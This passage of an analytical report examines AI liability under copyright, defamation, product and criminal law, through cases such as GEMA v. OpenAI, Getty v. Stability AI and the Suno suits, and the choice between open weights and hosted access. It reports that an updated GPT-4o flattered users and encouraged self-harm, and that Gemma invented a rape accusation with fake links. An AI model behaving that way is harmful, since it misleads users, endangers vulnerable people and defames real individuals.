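The judges reasoned that the model contained the lyrics because simple prompts could extract them and the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words. But German law counts any physical form of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, even indirectly. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the judges therefore thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters.

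OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows companies to copy works for text and data mining. The judges accepted that it covers the copying needed to assemble a training dataset, because such copying does not affect the authors' ability to exploit their work. They found that it does not cover training that puts the lyrics themselves into the model. TechnoLlama criticises the judges for seeming to assume that memorisation always happens, and for making the exception depend on whether developers can prevent it. If other courts follow this ruling, a developer that removes duplicates and tests for memorisation will have a much better claim to the exception than one that only blocks answers.

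On the second infringement, the judges held OpenAI responsible because it controlled the process that produced the answers. OpenAI chose the data, trained the model and determined what the model memorised, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Users had typed only simple requests. The judges accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but did not think that asking for a chorus counted as provocation. CMS warns that users may still face a claim if they publish a copied answer without checking it.

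The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in both the model and its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. When TechnoLlama later asked ChatGPT for the lyrics to "Über den Wolken", ChatGPT refused on copyright grounds. Such refusals would keep the lyrics out of the answers, but the lyrics may still be in the model's weights. To comply fully without withdrawing the model or buying a licence, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, probably by retraining it.

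The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Munich judges saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, but an adviser to that court has since suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

The Munich court has since extended its reasoning to music. In July 2026 it ruled that the song generator Suno owed GEMA damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The case concerned six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work without keeping every detail.

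### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London decided a similar question the other way. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI started blocking certain prompts, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). A filter can thus remove much of the reason to sue over outputs, even if the model stays the same.

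That left a claim for *secondary infringement*, which covers importing or distributing an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was such an article. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible. But she held that an infringing copy must contain, or have contained, a copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

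The two rulings, which The Decoder presents as direct opposites, reached different results partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show the judges answers that matched its lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs and was suing over a model that, the judge found, held no copies. Mondaq reports her view that a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copied works. That seems to leave room for a claim against a model that can be shown to contain them.

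Getty won a small part of its case. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark, and Smith found that some of these infringed its trade marks. She held Stability AI responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the company had ultimate control over the training data. So the two courts largely agree, for similar reasons, on who is responsible for an output.

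In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability AI permission to appeal the trade mark findings (Popple and Acton, 2026). Getty's case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

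The outcome could change which precautions are worth taking. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of any work. If so, a model trained on unlicensed works might infringe even if it had memorised none of them, and removing duplicates would not help a developer in Britain. Lewis Silkin thinks such a ruling could have made every model of that kind unlawful to download there. A developer would then have to leave the works out or license them. If Smith's view stands, preventing memorisation should be enough to defeat this kind of claim.

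### Near access-freeness

A developer that trains a model on protected works would like assurance that the model will not copy them, but testing can't provide it because nobody can try every prompt. *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a mathematical guarantee called *near access-freeness*. American law treats a work as a copy of a similar earlier one only if its author had access to the earlier work, so the guarantee compares the model with one that was trained without access to the protected work.

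Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. For each protected work c, let q(y | x) be the same probability for a "safe" model trained without c. The model is near access-free with parameter k if, for every prompt, output and protected work,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × q(y | x).

The model is then at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce a close copy of c. If k is 3 and the safe model would produce a copy by chance once in a billion answers, the model would do so at most eight times in a billion.

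Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a separate model on each half. For every possible answer, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 100%. Suppose a user asks for the chorus of a song in the first half. The first model gives the chorus a probability of 90%, and the second gives it one in a billion. If the lower figures for all possible answers add up to 10%, scaling multiplies them by ten, and the combined model recites the chorus once in 100 million answers.

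*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that this protection can fail completely. Suppose the first model is certain to recite the chorus, while the second has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. The first model gives every other answer a probability of zero, so the chorus is the only answer for which the lower of the two models' probabilities is above zero. Scaling raises that probability from one in a billion to 100%, and the combined model recites the chorus every time. The inequality still holds, but only because k for this prompt has risen to about 30 (2^30 is roughly a billion).

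Cohen's proof uses a contrived model that looks up works by their ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user could get a whole Dr. Seuss book by describing its themes, without knowing a word of it. Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if it lets users copy works in this way regardless of the training dataset.

The guarantee can also fail over many prompts, even when k is fixed and very small. Each answer may reveal up to k bits of the training data, and Cohen constructs a model from which a user can recover the entire dataset by sending enough prompts.

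These are worst cases, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reported a practical attack on image models, although they tested a variant of the original method. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out a legal problem, which is that someone who copied a work has no defence just because they would otherwise have copied it from another source.

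### The clean-room alternative

Cohen instead asks that the model protect only users who do nothing to cause the copying, because no developer can stop a user from pasting in a poem and having the model repeat it.

The approach borrows from *clean-room design*, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. Any resemblance therefore can't come from copying. Cohen imagines the user working instead with a model trained on data that excludes the protected work c and anything derived from it. The user is *β-blameless* if, in that setting, the chance of producing something close to c, or to any other work missing from the data, is at most β. A training method gives clean-room protection at level κ if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model. Unlike near access-freeness,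 this guarantee covers everything a user does, including a long series of prompts.

Cohen shows that *differential privacy* can provide this protection. Differentially private training adds random noise so that no single item in the data can affect the model much. Adding or removing one item multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A lower ε means stronger protection and usually a less capable model.

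The guarantee applies to single items, so it is weak for a song that appears on a thousand websites. Cohen therefore requires *golden* data, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. A golden dataset could contain an album cover or a parody of it, but not both. If N is the number of protected works that the dataset draws on, the chance of copying is then at most

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

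With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. A user with a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in the clean room would have at most a 3% chance with the real model. At one in a million, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. (Cohen's own example with these settings gives a lower figure, apparently because it leaves out e^ε.) Cohen conjectures that careful users can achieve a β between one in a billion and one in a million. The formula is pessimistic because it adds up the risk for every work in the data, including works on different subjects.

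Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. A dataset of tens of thousands of items might be enough for fine-tuning and seems feasible, though expensive. But private fine-tuning protects only the works in the fine-tuning data, so a model that had already memorised "Atemlos" could still reproduce it.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more generally that such methods do not match copyright law, because they restrict lawful uses, such as learning from works whose copyright has expired, and miss expression that recurs across many items. Cohen agrees that mathematics can't replace the law, prefers to err on the strict side, and therefore requires the data to be golden.

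### Who should pay for a copy

Some copying will still happen, and Cohen proposes a simple rule for dividing the cost. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, and otherwise the user pays. Under the theory, fault should also depend on whether the user was blameless, but nobody can check that, not even the user, whereas experts can search a dataset and count copies.

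The rule is a proposal about who should pay, and Cohen does not claim that any court would apply it. It would give providers a direct financial reason to remove duplicates, since they could be liable for any they miss. A provider that bought data promised to be clean could pass the cost to the supplier. Users would no longer have to show that they prompted the model innocently, which can matter now under some commercial indemnities.

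The rule would probably produce the same result in the GEMA case as the Munich ruling did, because popular lyrics appear on many websites. But it could be unfair to users of models trained without differential privacy. Such a model may memorise a text that appears only once in its training data, and an innocent user would then have to pay for a copy they could not have foreseen. The rule also works only if the experts can inspect the training data.

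## Licensed and undisclosed training data

A developer that wants to keep protected works in its training data can pay the rights holders for permission. It can also choose not to disclose what the data contains, which makes it harder for anyone to sue. A developer can do both, because licensed data isn't always open to inspection. Data that is open to inspection may also be unlicensed.

The Common Pile is a public collection of text licensed for anyone to use. Suno, an American song-generator company, trained its newest models partly on licensed recordings, but the public cannot examine that data. Books3, a set of almost 200,000 books copied without a license, was openly available online until 2023.

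### How outputs push developers towards licences

If a song generator produces something very close to a protected song, the output may infringe copyright, and it is also evidence that the song was in the training data. In American claims over recordings, such output is useful mostly as evidence, because copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that merely imitates its sound. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. They used similar-sounding output mainly to argue that Suno and Udio had copied their recordings during training. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024) notes that these suits concerned full recordings, unlike the publishers' case against Anthropic over lyrics.

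A licence can settle claims over past copying, permit further training and set rules for what the model may produce, whereas a filter affects only future outputs. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 per book for three years of AI training, with half going to the author. The terms limited the model's quotations from a book to 200 consecutive words or 5% of the text.

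Buying a licence from one rights holder can weaken a developer's fair use defence against others. When American judges decide whether copying is fair use, they consider whether it harms the market for the work, and paying one rights holder helps show that a licensing market exists. That is probably why Universal and Sony asked for documents about Suno's licensing plans after it made a deal with Warner. A magistrate judge refused the request in April 2026, reasoning that settlements provide little evidence about such markets, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*. The labels objected that the Warner deal was a forward-looking commercial arrangement. If the refusal stands, companies can settle with one claimant with less risk of helping the next one's case, but the prices they pay will stay hidden.

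### The Suno and Udio settlements

Udio settled first. In October 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would pay compensation and take licences for both recordings and compositions. Udio needs both because a song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. Warner settled with Udio soon afterwards, and with Suno in November.

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in late 2025 with | Universal, Warner | Warner |
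| Major labels still suing | Sony | Universal, Sony |
| Can users download songs? | No | Yes, up to a monthly limit |
| Licensed product | Starstruck, demonstrated in April 2026 | v6 models, launched on 9 September 2026 |
| Earlier product | Kept for a transition period, with filters and fingerprinting | Retired when v6 launched |

Universal calls its preferred arrangement a *walled garden*. Users can make and share songs inside the app but cannot take them elsewhere, so the songs do not compete with Universal's artists on streaming services. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* reports that a Universal executive called this restriction a key reason Universal had not settled with Suno. The restriction is a substantial loss for users, since musicians can't release their songs outside the app. Universal also obtained more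 than a court would probably have given it, because American copyright law would not stop people from distributing songs that only sound like its recordings.

Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on different data than it used for its earlier models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), the data includes music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, and records of which of two generated versions users preferred. Suno's product chief said the data includes nothing from Universal or Sony.

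Suno agreed to retire its old models as part of its settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). The link between lawsuit and product change is therefore much firmer here than in many of the cases described above, where the change merely came after a lawsuit. But the American suits concern copying for training, so they are better evidence about copyright liability in general than about output liability.

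Suno still faces lawsuits despite its licences. Universal and Sony sued again on 18 September, alleging that Suno had found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists are suing over the use of their names and likenesses, which a record company's licence might not cover. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that could exceed $1 billion and has said it does not intend to settle.

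### GEMA v. Suno

A German case puts the outputs themselves at issue. GEMA, a collecting society, sued Suno in January 2025, ten months before it won its case against OpenAI over memorised lyrics. The Suno suit concerned six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA chose only six to keep the evidence manageable, according to the trade newsletter Complete Music Update. Suno did not dispute that it had trained two of its models on the six compositions.

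GEMA's staff gave Suno the lyrics, title and a style for each song, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered identical prompts between four and 176 times per song and obtained music with recognisable parts of the originals. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled that the models contained the songs and that Suno, rather than its users, was responsible for the outputs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* adds that the judges found that even offering the generator to the public was an infringement.

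Suno argued that GEMA had forced the matches with narrow prompts. The judges answered that repeating a prompt does not steer the result. Morrison Foerster expects this point to matter on appeal. Suno's objection has some force as an argument about harm, because a song that appears once in 176 attempts will rarely reach an ordinary user. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the model stores the song, because a long melody that nobody supplied must have come from the model.

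The judges also decided that the training was not fair use under American law. They gave most weight to the model's ability to generate music substantially similar to the originals, which they thought distinguished Suno from the AI companies that had won fair use rulings in the United States. American judges need not follow a German court's reading of their law. If they did, a developer whose model copied its sources could lose its defence for the training as well as for the output.

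Under the ruling, Suno must stop using the six songs, disclose what it earned from them and pay damages that the court has not yet set. Pinsent Masons reads the judgment as requiring separate permissions to train on the works and to offer the generator, so a company with only a training licence would still be exposed to liability. The judgment is not final. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Suno disagrees with it and is considering its options, including an appeal.

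### Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-known copyright payment in AI came from a 2024 lawsuit in which a group of authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books, and it did not concern outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* explains that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, calling it "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the books. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Alsup noted that Anthropic filtered Claude's answers, and said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

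Anthropic still faced a trial because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them. It settled that claim for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement does not release claims over Claude's outputs or license future training, so the $3,000 is a poor guide to what a licence should cost or what a court would award for a chapter reproduced in a model's output.

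But the ruling affects the price of licences. Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If other judges agree, a company whose model does not reproduce its sources can buy a used copy for a few dollars and has little reason to pay HarperCollins's $5,000 for permission to train. A company whose model's outputs do resemble their sources has a much weaker fair use defence, so it needs a licence more.

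Universal and Sony want to rule out that cheaper option by arguing that Suno's songs compete with the recordings used to train it. That competition could count against fair use even if no output copies anything.

### Why secrecy pays

Suno admitted early on that the tens of millions of recordings in its training data presumably included some belonging to the record companies, but it would not say which ones. The companies had listed 560 recordings in their complaint and had to examine the data themselves to find more.

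Suno agreed to an inspection in June 2025, withdrew its consent in July and agreed again in October, after a magistrate judge questioned its security concerns. The record companies' experts spent two weeks in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers, making a digital fingerprint of every audio file. Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, then compared the fingerprints with its database. The final matches arrived in January 2026, nearly 19 months after the lawsuit began. Universal and Sony said Suno had used "millions" of their recordings and asked to add 61,026 of them to the case.

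Judge Dennis Saylor indicated that the additional recordings belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The second suit lists 60,202 recordings. At the maximum of $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, possible damages are about $9 billion, compared with $84 million in the first suit. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion this year. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would be about $45 million, compared with $420,000 in the first suit. Suno's defenses in the second suit are fair use and copyright misuse, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

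PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the suit until he decides whether its training was fair use. Motions on that question are not due in the first case until June 2027. Udio has gained less from a similar delay. A New York judge refused in June to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio, so Sony filed a second lawsuit that could be worth over $4.5 billion, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026).

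Secrecy therefore delayed the larger claims and made them expensive to bring, but it did not prevent them. A songwriter suing alone could hardly have paid for the same inspection. A recognisable output may be the only evidence such a person has, so a company with secret data and a good output filter is very hard for them to sue.

Disclosing training data helps claimants just as directly. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data, and authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The suit came too late to be the only reason for that wording, but Meta's lawyers could have foreseen it.

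By contrast, the EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that rights holders can enforce their rights. Suno argued in a Munich court that such a summary would satisfy its copyright obligations, but the judges rejected this. A developer that discloses unlicensed works therefore helps potential claimants without gaining any protection.

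### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the best measure of secrecy across the industry, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company could publish. Twelve concern how the company acquired its data, including its top five sources of each kind and what it paid for licensed data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

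The method may explain part of the fall. The researchers replaced many of the indicators and added companies, and they had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies because those six did not submit reports. But Meta's score dropped 29 points and OpenAI's dropped 14, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before.

The index only weakly supports the idea that liability causes the secrecy. Companies were also very secretive about the computing power they used for training, which does not expose them to copyright claims, so much of their secrecy is probably meant to keep information from competitors. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency rather than to pressures on the whole industry. IBM's score also shows that a company can disclose a great deal under the same copyright law. IBM sells mostly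 to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

### Models trained on open text

A developer can avoid paying licence fees or hiding its training data by using only works that are out of copyright or that their owners have released for anyone to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model trained only on such works can perform. The team collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, such as research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

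The second model scored about 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, trained on a similar amount of text, scored about 46%. It was also better at writing code. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored about 64% and Llama 2 about 76%. The lower score probably reflects the training data, since people release far more scientific papers than personal blogs under open licences.

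Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models are much better. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model that Alibaba released in 2025, scores about 77% on MMLU. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of licensing, but it does suggest that the supply of open text is a serious limit. Today's leading models are far ahead of all of these. The gap may be easier to close for image models. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan and colleagues, 2023) trained an image generator on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, and people rated its images about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a much larger unlicensed set.

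Open data is free to copy, but checking it takes a lot of human work. People often upload material under a licence they had no right to grant, and a developer that relies on that licence may still infringe copyright. Many open licences also require anyone who reuses a work to credit its author, and a model that repeats a passage from memory will usually leave out the credit.

### Who can pay, and who gets paid

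Large companies can afford to license data on a scale that others, such as university laboratories, cannot. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for posts from the discussion site Reddit. Licensing the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement for three years would cost $2.4 billion at HarperCollins's price. Suno had raised more than $400 million by the time it launched v6 in 2026, but its licences still cover only one of the three major record companies.

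Licensing may not shut small developers out altogether. Some rights holders charge a share of revenue, which costs a new company little at first. In its published terms, GEMA asks for 30% of a provider's net income, and one agreement covers the works of more than 100,000 members. These terms suit a start-up with subscribers better than a laboratory that gives its models away and has no income to share. The Common Pile team, most of whom worked at universities and non-profit groups, built a useful model without paying for data, but it was much weaker than the leading companies' models.

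Rights holders reply that not wanting to pay for material doesn't entitle anyone to use it for free. After the Munich ruling, GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* argued that AI companies must pay for licences "rather than helping themselves" to its members' work, and said that Suno had ignored repeated requests to take a licence. This argument is good against a company with paying customers, but weaker against a researcher who wants to study a model without selling music. It also assumes that the money reaches the people who made the work. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

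One proposal would pay each author according to how much their work influenced a particular output. An outside auditor would run an *attribution* method, which estimates how strongly each training example affected the output, and divide the money among those whose work scored highest. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can reduce those payments while following all the rules.

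Researchers trained a small language model on 20 old books and treated 15 of them as requiring payment to their authors. Under an attribution method called TRAK, those authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the 15 books while making it partly forget the five that required no payment. The authors' share fell to 26 cents, a drop of 62.5%. With another method, LoGra, it fell by 16.7%, to 60 cents.

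Both methods score an example based on how much training on it again would change the model. A passage the model has learned well therefore tends to get a low score, while a half-forgotten one gets a high score. Extra training on an author's work can thus lower its score and reduce what the author earns. A developer could do this without knowing which method the auditor used, and could defend each step as ordinary improvement of its model.

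The experiment used a very small model. The largest cut in payments came with a drop in the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in the authors' books, from 68% to 48%, though a language model acting as judge found its writing easier to match to the right book than before. Extra training alone, without the forgetting, reduced payments by only 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. A commercial developer might not accept so much damage to save on royalties, but it would have years to look for a less damaging way, and it could tell from each payment whether the last change had worked.

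## Open weights or hosted access

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and offer hosted access, or release open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Most responses to liability described so far depend on hosting. OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from writing Brian Hood's name because every answer passes through its servers. If liability rewards that control, it may discourage developers from releasing weights.

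### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Suppose a model invents a criminal conviction for a schoolteacher, and she complains. A company that hosts the model can find the exchange in its logs, block the claim within hours and, if necessary, withdraw the model. A company that released the weights can't do any of this for copies other people hold. It can publish a corrected version, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such fixes work only if the people using the model adopt them. The company also can't see how often the false claim comes up or who has read it.

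*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

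### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

On 31 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, published a letter to Google's chief executive about Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, when Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, it invented an accusation from a nonexistent state trooper and provided fake links.

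Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, reports that within hours of the letter, Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google did not mention the letter. In a statement quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and added, "We never intended this". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and the weights remained available.

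*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes her second letter, of 21 November, in which she objected that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google had chosen to release Gemma without safeguards it knew how to build.

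Gemini is a larger model and Google can filter its answers, so her comparison does not show that Google could have made a small downloadable model equally reliable. But a claimant arguing that Gemma is defectively designed would probably make the same comparison.

The episode is weak evidence that liability leads developers to stop releasing weights. Google was responding to a senator, although Robby Starbuck had already sued it over similar falsehoods. It also restricted only one form of hosted access and left the weights available, perhaps because withdrawing them would have had little effect on copies already in use.

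### The argument that liability favours closed models

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer that releases weights cannot prevent or correct harmful outputs from copies that other people run.
2. The law makes the developer pay for those outputs, even if somebody else has modified the model.
3. Claimants often have nobody else to sue.
4. Hosting the model would reduce the developer's liability by more than the release is worth to it.

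If all four premises are true, a developer that wants to make money will not release its weights. The premise about control is largely true, although filtering the training data gives some protection that lasts after release. Whether the law makes the developer pay depends on the kind of harm.

Releasing a model's weights may expose a developer to less defamation liability than hosting the model. A claimant has to prove publication, but when a stranger runs Gemma on a laptop, Google communicates nothing to the reader and has no way of knowing what the model wrote. If Google hosts the model, it delivers the text to the reader, and a complaint can put it on notice of a defamatory statement.

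Copyright law, however, could discourage developers from releasing weights. The Munich court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that a model can contain copies of song lyrics. If so, a developer that offers such a model for download would seem to be distributing copies, whatever users later do with it. The High Court in London rejected a similar claim against Stability AI, but only after finding that the company's model contained no copies of Getty's pictures.

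American product liability law gives component suppliers some protection when a finished product injures someone. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain that a supplier is generally not liable for the finished product unless the component itself was defective, and that a buyer who substantially alters a material usually takes over responsibility for it. A developer could invoke these rules if a start-up turned the developer's general-purpose model into a companion app that harmed a teenager. The defence would be weaker if the model had encouraged self-harm before the start-up changed it.

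In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks asked senators in 2023, on behalf of Stability AI, to rely on ordinary product liability principles and not to write new rules that assume one company controls everything from training to the finished app. The company had an obvious interest in this, since it ran filters on its hosted services but could not run them on the models people downloaded.

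When someone else modifies a model, that helps the original developer but does not always protect it from liability. In negligence cases, American courts often ask whether the later person's act was foreseeable, and developers publish weights largely so that others will modify them. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer can still be liable for a defect that was there from the start.

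*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why responsibility for the risks of modified models is hard to assign well. Those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the original model to recognise the risks they add. The original developer cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to place some duties on original developers, but warn that this could make those developers too restrictive.

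### Criminal liability for AI-generated abuse images

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, according to Casper and colleagues. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked whether German prosecutors could charge the person who published the model as well as the user who made the image. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed invented scenarios separately, then discussed them until they agreed.

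If someone publishes a general-purpose image model for download and a user in Germany makes an illegal image with it, the user commits the main offence and the publisher may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so if a company published the model, the defendant would be the company's legal representative. A conviction requires intent, not just carelessness, but a publisher who recognised the risk of such images and accepted it can have the necessary intent.

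Safeguards are the main evidence of whether the publisher accepted the risk of misuse. If they are state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely to succeed. If they are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the publisher accepted the risk. Safeguards must be current each time a user sends a request to a hosted model or downloads a downloadable one. A downloadable model that was well protected at release could therefore expose its publisher to prosecution over a download years later.

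Terms of use that forbid such images do not protect the publisher, and a prosecutor could cite them as proof that the publisher foresaw the danger. This gives publishers a perverse incentive to leave the ban out of their terms.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that if a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime, though they do not think this fully protects the original developer. Publishing from abroad does not give full protection either. German law applies if the user or the publisher acts in Germany, and it allows prosecutors to pursue this offence even when it took place entirely elsewhere and involved no Germans.

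Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish image models, especially photorealistic ones, clean their training data more strictly, release models in stages, keep safeguards up to date and use archives that allow removal. They prefer hosted models to downloadable ones because a host can respond to misuse. This advice is demanding. Scientists use permanent archives so that others can repeat their experiments, and a university group whose funding has ended may have nobody left to maintain an old model.

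Their analysis is an interpretation of the law, and they knew of no pending prosecution of an AI provider. Because prosecutors were involved, it is a useful guide to possible charges, but judges might disagree with it. The rule about downloads looks especially open to challenge, since it is hard to infer a researcher's intent from safeguards that became outdated after the researcher moved on to other work.

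Germany has prosecuted an internet executive on a similar legal theory before. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction in 1999, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues write that providers had no legal certainty until a new law in 2007.

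### The EU exemption for free software

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stated reason, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, is to avoid hampering innovation and research. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

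According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the damage covered includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. The exemption could therefore matter in cases like those families have brought against American chatbot companies.

Suppose a French start-up lets anyone download the weights of its health chatbot for free, but first asks for an email address, which it uses for advertising. The start-up also sells a hosted version. A man runs the free model on his own computer, follows its advice to double his medication, and ends up in hospital.

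The start-up would argue that it gave the software away, but the man would probably win on that point because of the email address. According to a chart by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024), supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. The directive makes an exception only for data used to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

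Without the email form, the case is hard to decide. The free download advertises a paid product, but nobody gave money or data for this copy. A court would have to decide whether that indirect benefit makes the release commercial, and heise online's *Software providers beware* reports that the scope of the exemption is under discussion. The release might also not meet the definition of free software, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change the software. Many developers publish weights but keep the training data and code secret, and some of their licences forbid certain uses.

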